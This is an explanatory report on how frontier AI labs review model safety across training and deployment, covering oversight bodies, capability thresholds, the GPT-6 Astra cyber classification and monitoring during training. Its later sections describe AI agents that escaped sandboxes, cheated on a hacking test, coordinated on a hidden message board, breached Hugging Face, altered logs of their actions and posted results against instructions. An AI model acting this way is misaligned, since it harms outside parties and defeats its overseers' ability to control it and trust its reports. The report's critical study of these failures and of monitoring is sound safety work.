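# Continuous ethics and safety review in frontier AI development

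## What continuous review is and who carries it out

Continuous review means repeatedly assessing an AI model's safety and ethics, from before its training until well after its release. It applies to frontier models, which are among the most capable yet built. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies' own employees do most of the reviewing, largely under rules the companies wrote. Boards of directors, outside evaluators and governments play smaller roles.

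The practice is still developing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, review centred on the decision to deploy a model, and the most dangerous cases were checked earlier. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company required a safety review each time a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI tightened its rules after an accident in July 2026, when its models broke into another company's systems during a test.

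### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network with no skills. In pretraining, engineers have it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, and software adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, to reduce the errors. This takes a lot of computing power and produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

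Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Much of a model's ability to work alone over many steps comes from this stage, but so do some bad habits, because a model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test any of them.

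Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff start using the model for real work, often to write code or run experiments for the next model. Release makes it available to customers or the public. After release, the developer usually keeps changing the model by training it further, giving it new tools, and making smaller, cheaper versions.

A review point is a moment at which work may continue only after a recorded decision, and it can fall at any of these transitions. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so reviewers must work from forecasts, threat models and security plans. Even so, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk-management work before the final training run because doing it then keeps the burden small.

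Reviewers can also step in partway through training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is safe enough to proceed. It calls this an aspiration for now and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

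Reviewers need different evidence at each stage. During research, OpenAI cannot yet be confident of the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers and users intend), so it relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Once staff or customers have the model, it can reach more of the outside world, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on limits built into the surrounding system. A reviewer at the research stage therefore mainly judges whether the containment will hold, while one deciding on staff use must judge how the model will behave with real files and permissions.

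After release, a date or an event may trigger a review. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet Californian and European law, the company decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. For models under the EU's AI Act, it reassesses sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after further training, a riskier integration or a serious incident. OpenAI need not update the report if, for example, the model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

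### Why one check before release is not enough

The case against relying on a single check predates the July accident. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, pointed out that testing before release does not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. An AI agent inside a laboratory could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. METR compared this kind of development to research on dangerous pathogens, where society demands strong security long before anyone deploys a product.

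Evidence for that forecast came eighteen months later in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, which describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within days of each other. In one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without their usual guardrails, along with a more capable unreleased model, cheated on a test of hacking ability. They escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

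The public had no access to any of the models involved, so a review just before release, however good, would have come too late for Hugging Face. In the first incident, the harm happened while OpenAI was measuring what the models could do, which reviewers need to know. A dangerous test therefore needs its own review. Two incidents at one company are little evidence of how often such incidents happen, but they show that an unreleased model can hurt outsiders.

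The other half of the argument concerns what happens after release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, several changes can bring an existing model back for review:

- a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights;
- a significant new feature that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- an update, or a smaller model trained from it, with an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

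Even an unchanged model can turn out to be more capable than reviewers thought, because people find better ways to prompt it and better software to wrap around it. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. Some harms are also hard to measure in advance. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may address influence operations and similar manipulation better than testing beforehand.

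Repeated review takes computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases. These burdens don't undermine the argument above, but a company under commercial pressure might be tempted to reduce them by doing fewer checks, so it matters who has the power to insist on those checks.

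### Safety review and ethics review

In a safety review, reviewers assess whether a model could cause severe harm through misuse, accident or its own unauthorised actions. In an ethics review, they assess whether a model or project treats people acceptably, and they count harms too small or diffuse to be catastrophic. The two overlap, but the bar for severity in a safety review can be very high. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other things, risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. A chatbot that made millions of lonely people slightly more dependent on it would fall far below both thresholds.

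Persuasion is an example of a subject that has moved across the line. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company instead addressed persuasion through usage bans, misuse investigations and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A year later, the *Frontier Governance Framework* included harmful manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI still called its approach exploratory. Anyone judging whether a review was complete should therefore ask which process covered a given harm, since a safety review may not have examined it.

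Google DeepMind has combined ethics and safety review more openly. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks and reviews both ethics and safety assessments.

### The powers to advise, approve and stop

Reviewers can hold different powers. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may decline. An approver has to say yes before work continues. A reviewer with the power to stop can halt work already under way or reverse a decision already made, but that power is of little use if the reviewer doesn't learn of the trouble in time. In practice, these roles can be distinguished by what happens when the reviewer does nothing. A project goes ahead if an adviser stays silent but waits if an approver does.

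Medicine has long experience with continuous review. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule governs much research on human subjects. Each study it covers needs approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics board, unless it is exempt. The board has at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. It re-examines approved studies at least once a year, except for certain low-risk studies and those that have reached data analysis. It can suspend or end a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Officials at the institution may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected.

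Clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, usually a small group of outside clinicians and statisticians. In many trials neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the drug, so the people running the trial cannot easily see harm building up in one group. The committee can see it because it compares the groups at set intervals, and it checks the results against a stopping rule that the trial's designers fixed in advance.

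Such a rule has to account for repeated checks. If a committee checked a useless drug five times, at evenly spaced points, and applied the usual 5% standard for a significant difference each time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common remedy, requires very strong evidence at early checks. With five checks, the difference between the groups must exceed about 4.6 standard errors at the first and about 2.0 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

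A monitoring committee usually only advises, and the trial's sponsor decides. Its advice carries weight because its members are independent, they see data that the sponsor does not, and everyone agreed on the rule before the results came in. AI companies have borrowed the idea of a limit set in advance, in the form of capability thresholds, but the independence has been harder to copy. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, AI reviewers mostly have to infer danger from proxy tests, whereas a trial committee can count deaths.

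### Review bodies at three companies

OpenAI's main internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, staff give the group a report on the model's capabilities and, where needed, another on its safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives. It also makes the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, decides whether to deploy, and may act without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership can therefore approve a deployment that its reviewers advised against, which the rule for research ethics boards does not allow.

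The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI has also made the committee responsible for approving the overall framework for model launches, which is different from approving each launch. Zico Kolter chairs the committee. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, a founder of the alignment field who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano also advises the US government's AI standards centre, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

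Parts of this arrangement are changing. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. That month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Read literally, that requires a safety review between stages but leaves the group's involvement optional.

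Anthropic gives more of the decision to named individuals. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate and whether to deploy it. If a model needs stronger safeguards, they report their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, before going ahead. The trust's influence comes mainly from its power to elect directors.

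Google has the most review bodies. According to its *Progress Report* (February 2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while separate forums and expert risk reviews cover the products built on those models. Google also has advisory councils. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an AGI Safety Council that recommends safety measures for artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks). It works with another advisory body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles.

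| Body | Members | Power | Date of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** Safety Advisory Group | Members and chair chosen by company leadership; one-year terms | Advises | April 2025; still in use November 2026 |
| **OpenAI:** chief executive or delegate | One person | Approves deployment and accepts remaining risk | April 2025 |
| **OpenAI:** Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation, including Zico Kolter (chair) and Paul Christiano | Reviews decisions; the full board can reverse them | Powers April 2025; these members September 2026 |
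| **Anthropic:** chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two company officers | Approve deployment | 2025 |
| **Anthropic:** board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Directors; trustees with no financial stake | Receive certain decisions before deployment; the trust elects directors | 2025 |
| **Google DeepMind:** Launch Review forum | No public list found | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
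| **Google:** application launch forums | Expert reviewers | Review product launches | February 2026 |
| **Google DeepMind:** Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Evaluates projects and advises | December 2025; co-chairs from an undated page |
| **Google DeepMind:** AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, a co-founder | Advises on extreme risks | April 2025 and an undated page |
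| **Google:** AGI Futures Council | Google senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises management and the board | February 2026 |

The co-chairs and Legg's role also appear on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, where King's title is vice president for responsibility.

These descriptions of Google's structure predate a large reorganisation, so it is uncertain how much of that structure survives in late 2026. On August 5, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over day-to-day management. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people in early September from the laboratory to the global affairs organisation, which is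 closer to Google's lobbying and policy work. Some people inside the company feared that the move would make the team less independent and worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

Moving the team may not have abolished any council or changed who approves a release, but it could still weaken review if the people who gather the evidence now report to managers whose main job is Google's standing with governments. For a Google model released since September 2026, an assessor should ask to see the Launch Review decision itself and find out who prepared the evidence for it and whom they reported to.

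## Setting danger thresholds and stop rules in advance

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. Companies set thresholds early because people may judge danger differently once they have a finished model they want to sell. Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders hold the company to it.

### From a harm to a rule

Developers build a threshold in four steps. OpenAI followed them for biological weapons in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

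1. They name a harm. OpenAI is concerned here with severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A terrorist attack with a known pathogen could reach that scale.
2. They describe the ability that would make the harm possible. A lack of expertise holds back many would-be attackers. OpenAI's lower biological threshold, called High, is therefore the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
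3. They choose tests for that ability. Nobody can responsibly ask novices to build weapons, so OpenAI uses stand-ins, such as automated questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. For each automated test it sets an indicative threshold, a score which suggests that the model may have reached the level. A slower investigation can follow, with outside experts or laboratory studies.
4. They fix what must follow. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft, and must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

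Test scores can overstate or understate a model's dangerous abilities. A model could do well on questions about laboratory methods and still be little use to a beginner in the lab, or it could do badly because the testers prompted it poorly. To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best supporting software available. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone does not determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

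### OpenAI's and Google's levels

OpenAI sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research). A model is High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many heavily defended systems without human help.

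Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, also has two kinds of level. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Google has defined such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers the same group of weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around basic oversight.

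Google and OpenAI define "Critical" differently. A model reaches Google's Critical level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale. That is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level, so a model could be Critical at Google but only High at OpenAI.

| Level | What the company requires before release | What it requires during development |
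|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** High | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Security controls; for cybersecurity, also safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| **OpenAI:** Critical | The same test of sufficiency, at a higher level of danger | Sufficient safeguards whatever the release plans; a halt until the company has specified a Critical standard |
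| **Google:** Tracked | An acceptable remaining risk | Adequate security; for stealth and situational awareness, also an acceptable risk from high-risk internal use |
| **Google:** Critical, for misuse | An acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case | Adequate security |
| **Google:** Critical, for AI research | An acceptable remaining risk, with a safety case | Adequate security; the same risk review before high-risk internal use |

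The companies differ most in what they require during development. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Google makes further development conditional on adequate protection of the model's weights, but it has no equivalent instruction to halt. For dangerous misuse abilities, it requires safeguards on the model's behaviour only before external release.

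Google justifies this by arguing that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. That is a reasonable answer to the risk of a rogue employee, but it does not help if the model itself breaks out during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Google addresses that danger separately by periodically assessing any model that reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, but even there it does not make the resulting safeguards a condition of further training.

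Google also warns that it may not choose specific safeguards until a model reaches a given level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. OpenAI later faced the same problem.

### How strict to make a threshold

Precise thresholds are easier to check. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is unusually precise. A model would reach it, for example, by causing a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Google's nearest equivalent is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which leaves room to argue about how much acceleration is substantial.

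Specific thresholds also make it harder to relax a standard quietly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, included specific thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests. Outsiders could see this only because xAI had published those thresholds in the draft.

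But a number chosen in advance may measure the wrong thing. Test questions leak into training data, and a test that looked hard when it was designed may be a poor guide to real attacks two years later. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. A sensible compromise, which both companies roughly follow, is to investigate when a model reaches the chosen number and have people interpret the findings. This gives those people a lot of discretion, which a company that wants to release the model can use to justify doing so.

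When the evidence is unclear, developers must also choose whether to wait for proof that a model is dangerous or act as soon as they cannot rule the danger out. The case for acting early is that a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary delay. If it would do 100 times as much harm, and the delay would prevent that harm, then delaying has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Waiting for proof also rewards weak testing, because a company that tests less thoroughly is less likely to find evidence that would require it to act.

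No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a company that always acted on doubt might never release anything. In practice, it will decide for itself when the doubt is small enough. OpenAI leans towards caution in the *Preparedness Framework*. It starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach the Critical level. The framework does not specify how much doubt is enough to act on, or what evidence would remove it.

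A threshold also needs a margin, because abilities grow between tests. Google sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level so that a test triggers the alert before a model reaches that level. If, for example, scores on a hacking test rise by 5 points a month and the company tests every three months, the alert threshold has to be at least 15 points below the danger level. It should be lower still to allow for measurement error and better ways of prompting the model. A sudden jump in ability would make this margin unreliable, which is a reason to test more often when progress speeds up. Google says it may do so.

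If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the dangerous level, Google may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. That can be the right response if the threshold was badly placed, but it is also an easy way to remove an inconvenient alert. A reviewer should therefore ask for the reasoning in writing, along with the results that prompted the change.

A margin is also of little use without a testing schedule. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies they studied at 10% or less on specifying how often they would test. Naver, a South Korean technology company, was an exception and committed to evaluations every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

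### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed how much the frameworks commit companies to do. They covered all twelve companies that had published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The study scored each framework against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. The possible scores for each criterion were 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework got 0% if it did not mention the criterion's subject, 50% if it addressed the subject moderately but left important gaps, and 100% only if it was exemplary. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may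 consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
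| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| **Median** | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| **Best score on every criterion** | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The low marks partly reflect an ambitious benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Even so, the bottom row shows that a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. For analysing risks, though, it would have scored only 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to set thresholds well.

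Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their danger thresholds. None scored above 10% for putting numbers on how well the safeguards for a released model must work, for example by requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed. Without such a number, a company can know that a model is dangerous and still have no agreed way to tell whether its safeguards are good enough.

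Promises to stop were also weak. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of companies' policies, but the conditions vary greatly in strength. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI the top score of 50% for a clear commitment to halt, and gave most of the others 25% or less. Even xAI, one of these four, promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances.

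Several companies also allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The rationale is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can use another. Stelling and colleagues worry that if every company reasons this way, standards could fall across the industry.

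The study has important limits. It graded companies on what they wrote, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high or with promises it does not keep. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third. Some of the scores are out of date because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and Google, which lost marks for having mostly one level per risk, has added its Tracked levels.

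### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

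Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened the security around Astra, extended monitoring to all its uses as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. It had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that the Astra slowdown could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns. By then Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

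The episode also shows how quickly a margin can disappear. OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February, about six months before the warning.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had Astra target a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found unknown weaknesses in both and turned them into working attacks.

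This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, though it does not match the written threshold exactly. OpenAI's definition refers to flaws of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert tests it described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI therefore used judgement and chose the more cautious classification. A company in more of a hurry could have read the definition narrowly and classified the model as High.

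Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a model after a Critical finding if it shows that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI argued that they did, both for people misusing the model and for the model acting on its own.

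OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. When tested on attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added other safeguards, including automated filters and stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky, and initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI relied on better alignment, and on monitoring that can stop a task automatically, to guard against unauthorised action by the model. It built decoy tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believed that the safeguards it already had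 on its public products would have prevented the original break-in.

These are large improvements, but they don't settle whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the trick requests, and OpenAI's announcement gave no failure rate for all the layers combined. The decoy tests recorded no attempts, but this is weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour than against frequent misbehaviour. After 100 clean tests, for example, a true rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. Above all, OpenAI had not published a required refusal rate beforehand, so nobody outside the company could check whether 91.5% was a pass.

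OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a favourable answer. According to Fortune (2026), it saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI also admitted that restricting access would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

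Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, made the sharpest criticism, that OpenAI was improvising protections it should have written down beforehand. In April 2025 OpenAI had listed detailed safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it classified Astra as Critical. The campaign credited OpenAI with pausing some of the work on Astra and with recognising the problem in August.

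The critics are right about the missing update, but it is less clear whether OpenAI also broke its rule on halting development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, confirms that some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls while much of the rest stayed on hold. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not yet apply when it had only failed to rule out Critical abilities, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by the time it made the finding. The rule's wording allows this argument, since it does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or have anyone outside the company approve it. The rule is also voluntary, since OpenAI left it out of the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law, as Not For Private Gain pointed out.

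OpenAI promised in August to revise the *Preparedness Framework*. On September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The threshold partly worked, because it gave OpenAI a reason to slow down before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous. But OpenAI worked out what would make the model safe enough only once the model was waiting for release, which thresholds are supposed to prevent.

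## Reviewing a model while it is being trained

Developers test for capability thresholds at intervals, but a model keeps changing between tests. A reviewer who follows the training run can spot an unwanted behavior while it is still rare, and engineers can then fix the cause before further training strengthens it. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, because at that stage the model uses tools, runs code and may be able to affect other computers.

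### What a reviewer can examine

The most useful evidence is usually the transcript of each attempt at a task, which contains the model's commands, its final answer and often a chain of thought (text in which the model reasons before acting). A large run produces too many transcripts for people to read, so developers use software to find the suspicious ones. The system that OpenAI described in August 2026 starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every fragment of text. They pass possible problems to AI investigators, which take more computing power and check the whole sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

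Trends can reveal more than single transcripts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a retrospective review of a training run that had helped produce the model mainly responsible for the July break-in. During the run, the model increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools. Training sometimes reinforced this behaviour. One agent (a copy of the model working on its own) was asked to recreate a piece of software, but it broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. A reviewer tracking the rate of such behaviour could have raised the alarm before the run ended.

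Reviewers should also check the tasks. The July incident grew out of ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a secret message board during the incident. A persistent model with an impossible task and no approved way to give up has a strong incentive to cheat. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

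All this depends on the transcripts being informative. If graders penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, it may learn to leave out the reasoning and keep the behaviour. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Even then, the reasoning may become harder to follow as models improve. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of improperly sharing sensitive information. They warned its board that models' written reasoning could become opaque to human supervisors. A research manager at OpenAI fully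 agreed with their recommendations on this.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several chances to stop the work that led to the break-in. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the June 27 alert, and Not For Private Gain adds the date testing resumed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or decided |
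|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents in a shared software service | No recorded response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this, and saw an agent using the message board |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff decided the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it crashed | Security staff opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service |
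| July 7–8 | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop tests on July 19; it linked its agents to the break-in on July 20 and disclosed this on July 21 |

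The June 27 alert was the clearest missed opportunity. Responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Staff could never finish a hacking test if they stopped it every time it produced activity that looked like hacking, but this activity showed that containment had failed, because the agents were supposed to be working separately inside closed environments.

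Information that staff had learned also did not reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Security staff blocked a known route to higher privileges, but OpenAI did not yet understand the wider implications for containment and alignment. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. The model that had caused the incident was then returned to the same kind of test, and its agents had a new board within about a day. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI did not identify who approved the restart.

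Some employees had objected much earlier. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes emails from two employees telling top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed. The Times saw the messages, so the evidence is stronger than recollection alone. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all security concerns seriously.

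The employees were right about the gap, because OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on June 27.

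Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine only July 7 to 13. Their report does not test OpenAI's account of the decisions in May and June, but it does show how much of the agents' behaviour an automated score can leave out. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. They could already produce the answers to the test by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring system worked so that they could pass the answers off as legitimate. They also altered records of their own actions.

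OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

### Who receives a warning and when work stops

Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default on June 27, when the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring first detecting the activity, so dangerous behaviour could continue for about an hour. That is a long time for agents. Hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours of one finding a way in.

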